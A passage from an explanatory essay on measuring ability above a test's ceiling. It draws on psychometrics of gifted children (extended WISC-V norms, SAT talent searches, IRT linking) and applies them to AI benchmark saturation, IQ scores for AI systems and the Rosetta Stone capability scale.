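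Rankings change less predictably. On the image benchmark, models in the top ten moved by at most two places. *Hard or Mislabeled?* also notes that a stricter correction removed 13% of the best model's original successes, because the old labels had given credit for objects that weren't in the picture. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) re-scored 16 systems that translate questions into database queries and found far less stable rankings. Systems moved by five places on average, one rose from 14th to fifth, and two former leaders fell. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025), correcting GSM8K moved DeepSeek-R1 from third-lowest to second place.

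Faults can also make a benchmark look unsaturated when it isn't. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked physicists to review questions from six physics benchmarks. Of 308 apparent errors, the reviewers blamed 194 on the question or its answer key, 95 on the grading and only 19 on the model. One grading program gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the key had the equivalent √6P/18. After the review, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol rose from 47% to 79% on the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level problems, and from 61% to 87% on CMT-Benchmark, which covers condensed matter theory.

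GPT-5.6-Sol also rose from last to first of three leading models on PHYBench, but that may partly reflect a selection effect. On PHYBench and three of the other benchmarks, the physicists reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt. Removing the faulty ones helps that model more than rivals that had failed different faulty questions. On the remaining two benchmarks, the physicists reviewed questions regardless of the model's results. Its lead over Anthropic's Fable 5 shrank from 7.5 points to 2.0 on one of these, CMT-Benchmark, and grew from 3.7 to 9.3 on the other, CritPt, a set of research-level problems. The CritPt comparison is rough because the earlier scores came from another tester and covered more questions.

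Correcting faulty labels can make small differences between scores near the top of a saturated benchmark meaningful. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) describes relabelling parts of 15 benchmarks that researchers had regarded as saturated. On most of them, over half of the models' failures were due to faulty labels, but some real failures remained. Once the answer keys are correct, a model marked down for three errors has at least made fewer real errors than one marked down for nine. But if a system makes no errors on the corrected version, its score sets no upper limit on its ability, as with the pupil who scored 50 out of 50.

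### Using the estimates

A school authority can reasonably use a finite estimate for perfect scorers when it needs an average and few pupils have perfect scores. In a group like the one Briggs analysed, with two perfect scores among 1,500 pupils, placing those two at 6 logits instead of 4 raises the mean by less than 0.003 logits. If a fifth of the pupils had full marks, the same choice would raise it by 0.4. The lower bound is useful for an individual pupil because it can show that the pupil has passed a threshold, or that most items on the next test should be above θ = 3.

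Estimates from perfect scores are an unsafe way to measure progress. If a pupil gets full marks on a 50-item test in autumn and on a 100-item test of the same difficulty in spring, Warm's method shows a gain of 0.7 logits, all of which could come from the extra items. The estimates also cannot rank two pupils who get perfect scores on the same test.

An analyst of AI systems can use these estimates in the same ways, but with more conditions. The lower bound holds only if the answer keys are correct and the system hasn't seen the answers. Comparisons are riskier because different developers often report different benchmarks. If one system gets full marks on 50 items and another on 500 of the same difficulty, Warm's method estimates the second system's ability as 2.3 logits higher, although the first might have done just as well on the longer test. A published estimate should include the number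 of items, the rule used to calculate it and the lower bound, since only the lower bound can be calculated from the answers without assuming a population or adding a mistake the system didn't make.

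## Gifted children: extended norms and harder tests

Psychologists who test gifted children have two main ways to get past a test's ceiling. The first is to extend the norms, the tables that convert a raw score into a position within a reference group, so that the highest raw scores no longer all convert to the same result. This method gets more information from answers the child has already given, but it relies on an assumption about how rare high ability is. The second is out-of-level testing, also called above-level testing, which collects new answers by giving the child a test built for older pupils.

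### Ratio and deviation IQ

To calculate the first IQ scores, examiners divided a child's mental age, the age at which the average child does equally well, by the child's real age and multiplied by 100. An eight-year-old who performs like an average twelve-year-old has a ratio IQ of 150. But average performance stops rising around adulthood. A four-year-old needs a mental age of eight to reach an IQ of 200, but a fourteen-year-old would need a mental age of 28, and the average 28-year-old does about as well as the average 20-year-old. Ratio IQs also spread out more at some ages than at others, so the same score can be much rarer in one age group than in another.

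Modern tests use deviation IQ, which compares a child only with others of the same age:

IQ = 100 + 15z

Here z is the number of standard deviations between the child's result and the average for that age. If results follow a normal curve, each IQ has a fixed rarity. The fifth edition of the Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children (WISC-V), a widely used test for ages 6 to 16, has a norm sample of 2,200 children. The table shows how many of them would be expected at each level under a normal curve.

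| IQ | Standard deviations above the mean | Rarity of this score or higher | Expected number among 2,200 children |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 2 | 1 in 44 | 50 |
| 145 | 3 | 1 in 741 | 3 |
| 160 | 4 | 1 in 31,600 | 0.07 |
| 180 | 5.3 | 1 in 20 million | 0.0001 |

A publisher would have to test about 316,000 children to expect ten with an IQ of 160 or more. The sample would need to be larger still because children of different ages need different norms. The WISC-V converts raw scores separately for each four-month age band, and its sample of 2,200 children, spread over eleven years of age, averages about 67 per band. On any one score, fewer than one band in ten would contain a child at least three standard deviations above the mean.

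### Extending the Wechsler norms

Pearson, which publishes the WISC-V, extended the test's norms at the request of the US National Association for Gifted Children. *Extended Norms* (Raiford, Courville and colleagues, 2019) explains the method. Subtest scaled scores have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3. The ordinary norms stop at 19, three standard deviations above the mean, and the extended norms continue to 28, six standard deviations above it. Composite scores, which combine several subtests, now run to 210. Under a normal curve, about one person in nine trillion would have an IQ of 210 or higher, and far fewer people than that have ever lived.

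Raiford and colleagues used the original norm sample, in which only 16 children had reached 150 on any composite score, and results from 108 highly gifted children whom psychologists working with the association had tested. Such children are so hard to find that the extended norms came out five years after the test. In the gifted group, the average full-scale IQ rose from 134.9 to 136.3 under the new norms, the highest rose from 156 to 162, and about 43% of the children scored higher. The change was largest on verbal comprehension, where the top score rose from 155 to 180.

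Raiford and colleagues conclude that the extended norms differentiate better among highly gifted children. The norms separate some children who would otherwise have tied, but nobody in the gifted group had a full-scale IQ above 162, so the shape of the scale from there to 210 comes from the assumed curve. The validity evidence is also thin. Experts from the association confirmed that the scores were as they expected, but they had helped to supply the cases.

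The conversion tables show how heavily the scores depend on the curve. On Matrix Reasoning, a puzzle subtest, a child who has just turned six gets a scaled score of 20 for 22 raw marks and 26 for 25. Those three marks move the child from a level reached by one in 2,300 children to a level reached by one in 20 million. One lucky guess or careless slip could account for a large part of that difference.

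The ranking of the children is better supported than their exact scores. The WISC-V uses the same subtests for every age from 6 to 16, so a bright six-year-old gets questions that are hard for teenagers. In effect, it already contains an out-of-level test for young children. Under the ordinary norms, a child who has just turned six gets a score of 19 on Vocabulary with either 31 marks or the maximum of 54. Under the extended norms, 31 marks still gives 19 but 54 gives 28, and the difference reflects the extra marks earned on harder questions.

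Extended norms raise the maximum score much less for older children. At eleven years and four months, full marks on Vocabulary convert to 23, and full marks on Figure Weights, another puzzle subtest, convert to only 21. No conversion table can distinguish between two children who both get full marks.

Some specialists in gifted education have preferred to use an older test. Hoagies' Gifted Education Page's *Testing and Assessment*, a directory for parents and psychologists, lists an article that recommends a superseded edition of the Stanford-Binet intelligence test as a supplement because its ceiling is higher than newer tests'. The older edition has harder questions, but its scores compare today's children with a norm group from decades ago.

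### From Hollingworth to the talent searches

Out-of-level testing is about as old as the IQ test. According to *Discovering highly gifted students* (1992), the American psychologist Leta Hollingworth introduced it in 1916, when she gave the original Stanford-Binet to a boy known as Child E, aged eight years and four months. The test's tasks were arranged by age, so an examiner could give a child tasks meant for older and older children until the child began to fail them.

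Julian Stanley of Johns Hopkins University applied the idea systematically. He started the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY) in 1971 and ran the first talent search in 1972. Pupils aged about 12 or 13 who scored in the top few per cent on their school's ordinary tests were invited to sit college entrance examinations such as the SAT, which Americans normally take at 17 or 18 (Lubinski, Webb and colleagues, 2001). Their scores were bunched near the maximum on the ordinary tests but spread out on the SAT, much as the scores of pupils in their last year of high school did. By 1996, when Benbow and Lubinski published *Intellectual Talent*, a collection of research on the subject, almost 150,000 pupils a year were taking the SAT in talent searches across the United States.

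*Gifted Education*, a flyer from Duke TIP, which ran talent searches, gives the example of three pupils with near-perfect scores on a test for their own grade but very different scores on the SAT.

### What the harder items change

Suppose the examiner in the earlier example replaces the 50 items of difficulty 0 with 50 items of difficulty 4. The Rasch model gives these results for the two tests.

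| Ability (θ) | Expected score, easy test | Standard error, easy test (logits) | Expected score, hard test | Standard error, hard test (logits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0 | 0.28 | 0.9 | 1.06 |
| 2 | 44.0 | 0.44 | 6.0 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 47.6 | 0.67 | 13.4 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 49.1 | 1.06 | 25.0 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 49.7 | 1.73 | 36.6 | 0.32 |
| 6 | 49.9 | 2.85 | 44.0 | 0.44 |

The harder test raises the ceiling by four logits and spreads out the scores of able pupils. Pupils at θ = 3 and θ = 4 now differ by more than eleven marks, as do those at θ = 4 and θ = 5. On the easy test, only about two marks separated pupils at θ = 3 from those at θ = 5. The standard error at θ = 4 falls from 1.06 logits to 0.28.

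Smaller errors make the scores more reliable. In a gifted class whose abilities average 4 with a standard deviation of 0.5, real differences between the pupils would account for about 18% of the variation in their estimated abilities on the easy test and about 76% on the hard test. The same percentages give the share of a pupil's lead over the class average that should remain on a second sitting. The loss of the rest is called regression to the mean. A pupil who comes out one logit above the class average on the hard test can expect to be about 0.76 logits above it next time, compared with about 0.18 on the easy test, where most of the original lead was luck.

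Hoagies' Gifted Education Page summarises a study by David Lohman and Katrina Korb in which about half the pupils who scored in the top 3% one year were outside it the next. A harder test can reduce the turnover caused by measurement error, but not turnover that occurs because some pupils really do develop faster or slower than their classmates.

The last advantage is that the score is easier to interpret. A teacher can judge what a pupil should study next much more easily from "level with the average pupil about to leave school" than from "better than 99% of twelve-year-olds".

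A harder test has a floor as well as a ceiling. An average pupil would get about one of the 50 hard items right, and the test would measure that pupil as badly as the easy test measures someone at θ = 4. Guessing raises the floor further. If each hard item has four options and pupils guess when they don't know, the standard error at θ = 4 grows from 0.28 to about 0.37. The talent searches limited the number of pupils near the floor by inviting only those who had already done very well on an easier test.

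### Adult outcomes within the top 1%

Spreading out pupils' scores is useful only if the differences reflect something real. SMPY and similar projects have checked this against what the pupils did as adults. *Intellectual Precocity* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2021) reviews the results for more than 2,300 people in the top 1% of ability who took the SAT by age 13. The researchers divided them into quarters by their combined mathematics and verbal scores and followed them up more than 25 years later. Even the lowest quarter did far better than the general population. People in the highest quarter were more likely than those in the lowest to hold a doctorate, to have published research or literature, to hold a patent, and to have an income in the top 5%.

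Before the SAT was rescaled in the 1990s, a mathematics score of 500 out of 800 put a thirteen-year-old in the top 1 in 200, and a score of 700 in the top 1 in 10,000. An ordinary test for that age would barely have distinguished pupils at these two levels. Lubinski and Benbow report on two groups at the higher level, 320 people from SMPY and 259 from Duke TIP. In the SMPY group, 44% earned doctorates and 15% obtained patents, compared with 37% and 9% in the Duke TIP group and under 2% and about 1% in the general population.

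The gap also appears within ten years. According to a chapter in *Intellectual Talent*, Benbow's 1992 study of the top 1% in mathematics compared the highest and lowest quarters on achievement between ages 13 and 23, mostly in mathematics and science. The average difference was 0.80 standard deviations on continuous outcomes, such as later test scores, and smaller (0.46) on categorical ones.

Results like these bear on the threshold hypothesis, the idea that ability stops mattering for achievement above a certain level. *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise* notes that some scholars have supported it by citing Lewis Terman's study of gifted children, in which high ability did not guarantee eminence. Lubinski and Benbow reply that the studies behind the hypothesis could not have detected an effect. Detecting one requires a test with a high enough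 ceiling, a large sample, rare and demanding outcomes, and several decades of follow-up. If the test has a low ceiling, very able people all get the same score, and the score can't predict which of them will do better.

A pupil's pattern of abilities also helps predict the field they will later work in. In the late 1970s, 563 talent-search participants took tests of spatial ability designed for pupils in their last year of high school. By age 48, 160 of them had published research or obtained patents. Their SAT scores accounted for 10.5% of the variation in the field of that work, and adding the spatial tests increased this to 18%. Lubinski and Benbow point out that if the participants had taken these tests at the intended age of 17 or 18, nearly all of them would have been at the ceiling. Vanderbilt University's *Future career path of gifted youth can be predicted by age 13* (2007) reports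 a similar division among 2,409 participants. Those who were stronger in mathematics at 13 achieved more in science and engineering, while those stronger on the verbal section achieved more in the humanities.

This evidence supports the SAT's ranking of gifted pupils. It gives much weaker support to the size of the gaps between their scores, because a higher rate of patents among high scorers is compatible with almost any spacing of the scores. The SAT also has a ceiling, which some participants reached before they were 13.

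### Whether younger pupils take the same test

A score on an older group's test means the same thing for a younger pupil only if the questions work the same way for both. Benbow and Leroy Wolins tested this in a chapter of *Intellectual Talent*, using 59 mathematics questions from the January 1981 SAT. They compared 8,879 gifted seventh-graders, who are usually 12 or 13, with 7,351 high-school pupils.

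The test was at a suitable level for both groups. On a typical question, about 40% of the seventh-grade boys and 33% of the seventh-grade girls answered correctly, compared with 51% of the high-school boys and 42% of the high-school girls. The questions also kept roughly the same order of difficulty, with a correlation of 0.95 between the two groups. Benbow and Wolins concluded that the SAT measured individual differences about as precisely in seventh-graders as in older pupils.

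Even with a correlation of 0.95, the relative difficulty of individual questions can shift considerably between the two ages. Benbow and Wolins expressed difficulty in standard deviations of a normal curve. Given that correlation and the spread they report, a question's relative difficulty would typically shift by a little over 0.2, which is about the size of the average gap between the age groups (0.26 for boys and 0.21 for girls). In their own analysis, the variation from particular questions being easier for one age was nearly as large as the variation from age itself. It was more than five times as large as the variation from particular questions being easier for one sex, which was the bias they were mainly looking for.

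Nine of the 59 questions were easier for the seventh-graders. These seemed to call for abstract reasoning more than advanced mathematical knowledge. Such differences largely cancel out over a whole test, so total scores can still be compared, but scores on a short test made up of unrepresentative questions might not be comparable.

Warne, Doty and colleagues (2016), in *Above-Level Test Item Functioning Across Examinee Age Groups*, also found that item difficulties for gifted middle-school pupils correlated highly with those for older pupils, on a general school achievement test. In a second study, they compared gifted middle-school pupils with high-school pupils who had similar scores on a separate intelligence test. The older pupils finished SAT mathematics questions more quickly and were more familiar with the content.

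The scoring method can also change which pupils appear ready for advanced courses. *Differentiating Among High-Achieving Learners* (LeBeau, Assouline and colleagues, 2020) compared two methods on the results of 1,893 high-achieving pupils in grades four to six who took an above-level test of mathematics, reading and science. Classical scoring depends on the number of correct answers, while item response theory can take account of which questions a pupil got right, and so can separate pupils with the same total.

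How finely pupils are ranked depends on the model. In the Rasch model, two pupils who answer the same number of the same items correctly always get the same ability estimate. In the two-parameter model, each correct answer is weighted by the item's discrimination, so if two pupils have the same number correct, the one who got the more discriminating items right gets the higher estimate. This finer ranking isn't necessarily more accurate. The outcome studies would have to be repeated with both kinds of score to show which predicts better.

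### Schooling, selection and access

One objection to out-of-level testing is that it may reward advanced schooling. A twelve-year-old who has been taught algebra can answer questions that an equally quick classmate can't. Warne and colleagues warn that local curricula and individual educational histories may change how some items work. Their second study suggests that a lack of teaching usually counts against the younger pupils as a group. Within that group, though, pupils with tutors or ambitious schools have an advantage.

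The difference between ability and achievement matters more for some decisions than for others. A school deciding whether a pupil should skip a year of mathematics wants to know what the pupil can already do, wherever the pupil learned it. Inferring a general aptitude from the scores is harder to justify. Duke TIP, which promoted the tests, accepted that current measures don't reliably separate ability from achievement.

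The outcome studies have a selection problem. Participants had to do well on an earlier test, hear about the talent search and agree to take a long exam meant for people five years older, so they were probably more ambitious and better supported than other children of similar ability. *Improving Gifted Talent Development Can Help Solve Multiple Consequential Real-World Problems* responds that researchers have found the same pattern within the top 1% in random samples, which is a good reply to the concern about volunteers.

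A second possibility, which it doesn't address, is that high SAT scores at 13 got children into better programmes, and the programmes might explain part of their later success. Lubinski and Benbow cite a study that found similar differences after controlling for level of education and the calibre of the university attended. This makes the explanation less likely, though the study didn't account for summer courses, mentors or the encouragement of being told one is exceptional.

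Access to above-level testing is harder to defend. The Davidson Institute, which supports gifted education, says that university centres use these tests extensively but schools use them little, so a child's chance of taking one depends partly on whether a parent knows it exists. Entry rules exclude other children. To take the SAT in Benbow and Wolins's study, a seventh-grader had to score at or above the 97th percentile on an ordinary test, and scores near such a cutoff vary considerably from year to year. These problems don't invalidate the scores of pupils who are tested, but they make talent searches a poor guide to how many very able pupils there are.

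### Harder benchmarks for AI systems

The direct counterpart for AI is to replace a saturated benchmark with a harder one, which developers do regularly. One example is Humanity's Last Exam, the collection of expert-level problems from the previous section. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed questions, and the organisers rejected any that a leading AI model answered correctly (University of Sydney, 2026). When the benchmark came out in early 2025, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1% and o1 8%, while chatbots were scoring above 90% on popular tests.

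This procedure reliably produces a test with room above current scores, but it gives much less information about how hard the questions are. When a twelve-year-old scored 500 on the SAT, examiners already knew from the answers of large numbers of older pupils how difficult each question was and what a score of 500 meant. A question that every available model has failed might be slightly too hard for them or far too hard, just as a pupil with full marks might be slightly or far above the level of the test. Its answer key might also be wrong, so that correct answers were counted as failures. A system whose failures helped to select the questions is also at a disadvantage against one that played no part in the selection.

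Some of this problem goes away once newer systems get a fair share of the questions right, because their answers show which questions are harder, and an analyst can use that to place the older systems. Later AI systems therefore serve the same purpose as Stanley's older pupils. The strongest system at any time has no such group above it. A harder benchmark can show that this system beats its rivals, but at first it gives little information about how much harder the new questions are than the old ones. To estimate that, the analyst needs results from systems that have taken both tests, which the next section covers.

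### IQ scores for AI systems

The website TrackingAI gives AI systems the online IQ test of Mensa Norway, a society for people with high IQ scores, and converts the results using human norms. According to VentureBeat's *AI IQ is here* (2026), two systems, Grok-4.20 Expert Mode and GPT 5.4 Pro, tied for the lead at 145. That score is exactly three standard deviations above the mean, a round limit at which a score table might stop, so the tie may reflect the test's ceiling.

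A deviation IQ gives someone's rank among people of the same age. Applied to an AI system, it can at most show what share of people would do worse on the same questions under the same conditions, and the conditions are rarely the same. CryptoSlate's *OpenAI’s o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test* reports that o3 scored 136 on the public test but 116 on a private one that TrackingAI compiled. About one in 120 people would score at least 136, and about one in seven at least 116. The gap may exist because the public questions were in o3's training data, a more extreme form of the schooling objection, or because the two tests are not equally difficult.

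The test's format also matters. Voronoi's *Comparing the IQ of AI Models* (2025) compared 24 models and found that the ten highest scorers on the Mensa test all worked from text alone, while models that used images ranked lower. The original test consists of visual puzzles, so a text-only model needs a written version. Mensa's norms come from people who looked at the pictures, and nobody knows what IQ a person would get from reading the descriptions.

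A different site, AI IQ, uses AI benchmarks instead of an IQ test. Its creator, the entrepreneur Ryan Shea, converts scores on 12 benchmarks to "implied IQs", averages them within four areas (abstract, mathematical, programming and academic reasoning) and then averages the areas. VentureBeat reports that in May 2026 GPT-5.5 scored highest, at about 136, and that the leading score had risen by roughly 60 points in 30 months.

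Shea drew the conversion curves by hand. For benchmarks that are easier or more likely to have leaked into training data, he compresses the top of the curve so that a perfect score can't produce a very high IQ. This is a sensible precaution, but it means Shea sets the maximum by judgement. The curves amount to extended norms with no norm sample, whereas the WISC-V extension began with 2,200 children who had taken the test. Even there, the top of the scale depended on an assumed curve.

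Better calibration wouldn't solve the problem at the very top. An IQ of 160 means one person in about 31,600 scores at least that high. A system that outperforms everyone has no rank among people beyond first place, so any IQ assigned to it would come from extrapolating the tail of the normal curve.

### Human experts as reference points

People can serve as reference points even without IQ scores, provided some of them outperform the AI systems at the task. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise* applies this approach to the scale behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI builds by linking many benchmarks into a single measure of AI systems. The lab collected published human scores on those benchmarks and treated each group of people as another AI model in the analysis. Average people scored 0.55, skilled generalists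 1.54, experts working in their own field 2.54, committees of experts 2.97 and top performers 4.53. GPT-5, then the strongest model in the data, scored 2.81.

The apparent headroom between GPT-5 and the top performers depends on two human scores. A three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and a top player scored 90% on GeoBench, a test of working out where photographs were taken. The lab used the medallist's result as a score for the hardest level of MATH, although the medallist had answered questions from all levels. Leading AI systems now score above 98% on the 500-problem version of MATH, so the medallist's result can hardly place a person far above them. Most of the top performers' lead probably comes from one player's skill at geography.

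The lab also had to leave out eight of its 38 benchmarks, because average people ranked above experts when all of them were included. Researchers had mostly tested ordinary people on common-sense tasks, which are easy for humans but have been hard for AI, and had tested skilled people mostly on difficult science questions. Since the scale defines difficulty by what AI systems find hard, the ordinary people got a great deal of credit for tasks that are easy for humans. Benbow and Wolins checked for this problem with their correlation of 0.95, which indicates that twelve-year-olds and seventeen-year-olds find much the same questions hard. People and AI systems often find different questions hard, so a human group can serve as the "older pupils" only on questions where the two agree in difficulty.

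In a follow-up, *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), the same lab used four separate scales and nine human groups. At the end of August 2026, AI models were ahead of every human group on scientific knowledge and reasoning. The best model scored 94.6% on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science benchmark, compared with 81.2% for experts, and 80.9% on a chemistry benchmark, compared with 43.3% for experts. The lab suggests that these tests reward broad recall more than the ability to do science. Experts were still ahead of the models on abstract puzzles, and the best models were about level with skilled generalists on long practical tasks.

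These placements are based on sparse data. Only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark had a score, or about six per test-taker. To get a stable answer, the lab assumed that experts are at least as good as less skilled people on every scale, so the order of those groups is not a finding. Even so, four of its ten runs settled on a different solution that fitted the scores equally well. In that solution, the human groups were on average 2.71 units lower on the scale for practical tasks, low enough that the leading models would soon pass them all.

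Some human reference scales stop at human level by design. The OECD rates AI on nine five-level scales that describe progress up to full human equivalence, and it placed the AI systems available when the scales were introduced at levels 2 to 3. Such a scale can show how far AI is from human level in a given area, but every system that goes past human level would get the same top rating.

To repeat Stanley's method properly with AI systems, an evaluator would give the same hard questions, under the same conditions, to the systems and to people who outperform them, then check that both groups find the same questions difficult. This is still possible wherever human experts remain ahead. Elsewhere, the evaluator needs questions whose difficulty is known without anyone having solved them, which a later section covers.

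## Linking tests of different difficulty on one scale

Linking uses shared items or examinees to place scores from different tests on one scale. An analyst can use it to estimate how much harder a new benchmark is than a saturated one, and schools use it to follow a pupil from one year's test to the next.

### Equating and vertical scaling

Equating is the strictest form of linking. An exam board that writes a new form of an exam each year tries to keep the content, length and difficulty constant, and equating corrects for the small differences that remain. If this year's form is two marks harder, a 58 on it might count as a 60 on last year's. The aim is to make the scores interchangeable, so that no candidate has a reason to prefer one form.

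Vertical scaling links tests for successive school grades, which are designed to differ in difficulty and usually differ somewhat in content. The scores share a scale but are not interchangeable. For example, the easy and hard 50-item tests in the previous section are on one scale, but a very able pupil has good reason to prefer the hard one because it measures high ability far more precisely.

AI benchmarks are even less suited to equating, because separate groups write them on different subjects and in different formats, without designing them as a series. An analyst can put them on one scale only by assuming that they mostly measure the same ability.

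### How analysts build a link

The simplest design is to give both tests to the same examinees. Schools more often put a set of shared items, called anchor items, into both tests and give each test to its own age group. The anchors have to be easy enough that some of the younger pupils get them right and hard enough that some of the older ones get them wrong, since an item that everyone in one group gets right provides little information about its difficulty for that group.

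Suppose a test for eleven-year-olds and a test for fourteen-year-olds share ten items. In separate calibration, the analyst fits an IRT model to each group on its own and sets each group's mean ability to 0 and its standard deviation to 1. The same ten items then get two sets of difficulties. On the younger group's scale they average 1.5 with a standard deviation of 0.90, and on the older group's scale they average −0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.75. Because the items themselves haven't changed, the analyst looks for the straight line that turns one set into the other:

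θ(younger scale) = A × θ(older scale) + B

The ratio of the standard deviations gives A = 0.90/0.75 = 1.2, and matching the averages gives B = 1.5 − 1.2 × (−0.5) = 2.1. The average fourteen-year-old is at 2.1 on the younger group's scale, and a fourteen-year-old at 1.0 on the older group's scale is at 3.3. The analyst also divides the discriminations of the older group's items by 1.2 to keep every predicted chance of success the same. If both tests follow the Rasch model in logits, A is 1 and linking only shifts the scale by B.

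This mean-and-spread method is sensitive to a single odd anchor item. Other methods choose A and B so that the expected scores on the whole anchor set agree as closely as possible.

Joint calibration needs no transformation. The analyst fits all the answers at once, treats answers to items a pupil never saw as missing, and gives each anchor item a single difficulty. This method uses the data more efficiently, but it can hide an anchor item that works differently in the two groups. Separate calibration would show such an item as a point far from the line. A third approach holds the old items' difficulties fixed and estimates only the new ones, so that earlier pupils' scores don't change each time items are added.

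### How errors build up

The anchor items limit how accurate a link can be. Some items get relatively easier or harder between two ages, because schools teach the topic in between or because younger pupils approach the item differently. If these shifts have a standard deviation of 0.35 logits, ten anchors leave a standard error of 0.35/√10, or about 0.11 logits, in B. The analyst can reduce this error by adding anchor items, but not by testing more pupils.

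When linking errors are independent, the standard error grows with the square root of the number of links, reaching about 0.22 logits after four links and 0.33 after nine. Errors in the same direction add up much faster. A bias of 0.1 logits per link becomes 0.9 after nine. Errors in A multiply, so if each of five links stretches the scale by 5%, a distance at the far end comes out 28% too large. An error in A also distorts ability estimates more the further an examinee is from the anchors, which is a particular problem when measuring ability above a test's ceiling.

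School scales also depend on decisions that data cannot settle. In *The Impact of Vertical Scaling Decisions on Growth Interpretations*, Briggs and Jonathan Weeks (2009) built eight vertical scales from the same Colorado reading-test answers for grades three to seven. They varied the IRT model, the linking method and the method of estimating ability. Growth slowed in the higher grades on all eight scales, but the apparent size of pupils' gains depended on how far these choices stretched or compressed the scale.

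The spread of scores can depend on the scale even more. In *The Choice of Scale for Educational Measurement*, Wendy Yen (1986) discussed an American test series whose publisher had replaced a 1920s scaling method with IRT. The gap between strong and weak pupils widened from grade to grade under the old method but narrowed under IRT. Analysts can't use pupils' answers to choose between two such scales, because they can stretch the upper end of a scale, adjust the items' curves to match, and still predict exactly the same answers.

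### The Rosetta Stone scale

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied joint calibration to AI. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, covering about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The benchmarks share no items, so only the models that took more than one benchmark link them. They excluded any model with three or fewer scores.

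Their formula is close to the two-parameter model:

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is a system's capability, D is a benchmark's difficulty, α is its slope, and σ(x) is 1/(1 + exp(−x)), the same curve as in the earlier sections. The main difference from ordinary IRT is that each item is a whole benchmark, scored as a percentage instead of right or wrong. Many developers publish only the overall percentage, so this choice brings in far more data. Ho and colleagues acknowledge an odd side effect, which is that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight.

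The formula can compare systems that never took the same benchmark. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 1, and one system scores 88% on the old one and 50% on the new one. The logits of those scores are 2 and 0, so the new benchmark is 2 units harder. A second system takes only the old benchmark and scores 73%, which puts it 1 unit above that benchmark's difficulty. A third takes only the new benchmark and also scores 73%, which puts it 1 unit above the new benchmark's difficulty and therefore 3 units above the old one's. The third system is 2 units ahead of the second.

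The link is much less precise if the shared system scores near the old benchmark's ceiling. A score of 98% puts the new benchmark 3.9 units above the old one, but 97% would make it 3.5 and 99% would make it 4.6. An error of one percentage point either way therefore gives a range of 1.1 units, compared with 0.2 units around a score of 88%.

Real benchmark data contain bridges of this kind. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* lists scores on the mathematics benchmarks GSM8K (the school-level word problems from an earlier section), OTIS Mock AIME (a set of competition problems) and FrontierMath, which is much harder than either. Only five systems have scores on both of the first two. They got between 82% and 92% on GSM8K and between 1% and 7% on OTIS Mock AIME, so they were near the top of one and the bottom of the other. No system has scores on both GSM8K and FrontierMath. Other benchmarks also connect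 the three, so the scale doesn't depend only on those five systems, but the distance between GSM8K and FrontierMath has to be estimated indirectly, through a chain of links.

The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty leaves all the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling all the slopes while halving all the capabilities and difficulties. Ho and colleagues therefore set the scale by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning about pronouns, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale GPT-4 is at 1.60, o1 at 2.28, o3 at 2.51 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The formula predicts that o1 and o3 would score 91% and 92% on WinoGrande, so that benchmark would barely distinguish them. Anchoring the scale to a different benchmark changed the estimates very little.

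The formula fits the scores fairly well, accounting for about 86% of their variation with a typical error of ten percentage points. Ho and colleagues also tried a simpler curve, a straight line that rises to 100% and then stays flat, and it fitted just as well. The two curves differ most near a ceiling, where extra capability still raises the score slightly on the first curve but not on the second. Fit alone gives no reason to prefer either curve, so the distances that the formula calculates from scores close to 100% depend on a choice of curve, much like the choice between the logistic curve and the normal ogive for pupils.

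### Difficulty estimates for new benchmarks

Some of the hardest benchmarks in the paper appear to have difficulties far above the best systems' abilities. But Ho and colleagues warn that the newest benchmarks' difficulty is probably overestimated, because few systems do well on them and most scores are on the flat lower part of the curve.

Scores near zero cause the same problem as perfect scores, but at the other end of the scale. Suppose the strongest system, with an ability of 2.65, scores 2% on a new benchmark. The benchmark's estimated difficulty is 6.5 if the slope is 1, but 3.9 if the slope is 3. A few low scores can't determine both the slope and the difficulty, so the estimate may change a good deal once systems start to score in the middle of the range. Until then, the gap between the best system and the hardest benchmark is a poor guide to how much room the benchmark has left.

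### Time horizons and accelerations

To give the units some meaning, Ho and colleagues compared them with time horizons, a measure from the research organisation METR: the time people need for tasks that an AI system completes half the time. They fitted a line to about 60% of the systems that had both measures and tested it on the rest:

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

The fit had an R² of 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for the 18 individual benchmarks that had enough data. GPT-5's capability of 2.65 corresponds to a horizon of about three hours. The relation is exponential, so an error of 0.1 in capability changes the horizon by about 45%.

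The good fit shows that the two measures rank systems similarly and rise together. It gives less support to the formula at higher capabilities, where there were no systems to check it. The researchers found that the best systems improved by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). Their forecast for October 2028 extrapolates both this trend and the formula, giving a capability of about 4.4 and a time horizon of 17 weeks (interval 2.6 to 30 weeks).

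A common scale should also make it easier to notice when progress speeds up. Ho and colleagues tested this with simulated systems whose rate of improvement doubled at a known date. They fitted two straight lines that met at a breakpoint and counted an acceleration as detected if the second line was sufficiently steeper than the first. When noise was moderate and all systems sped up, they detected the change within two to three months.

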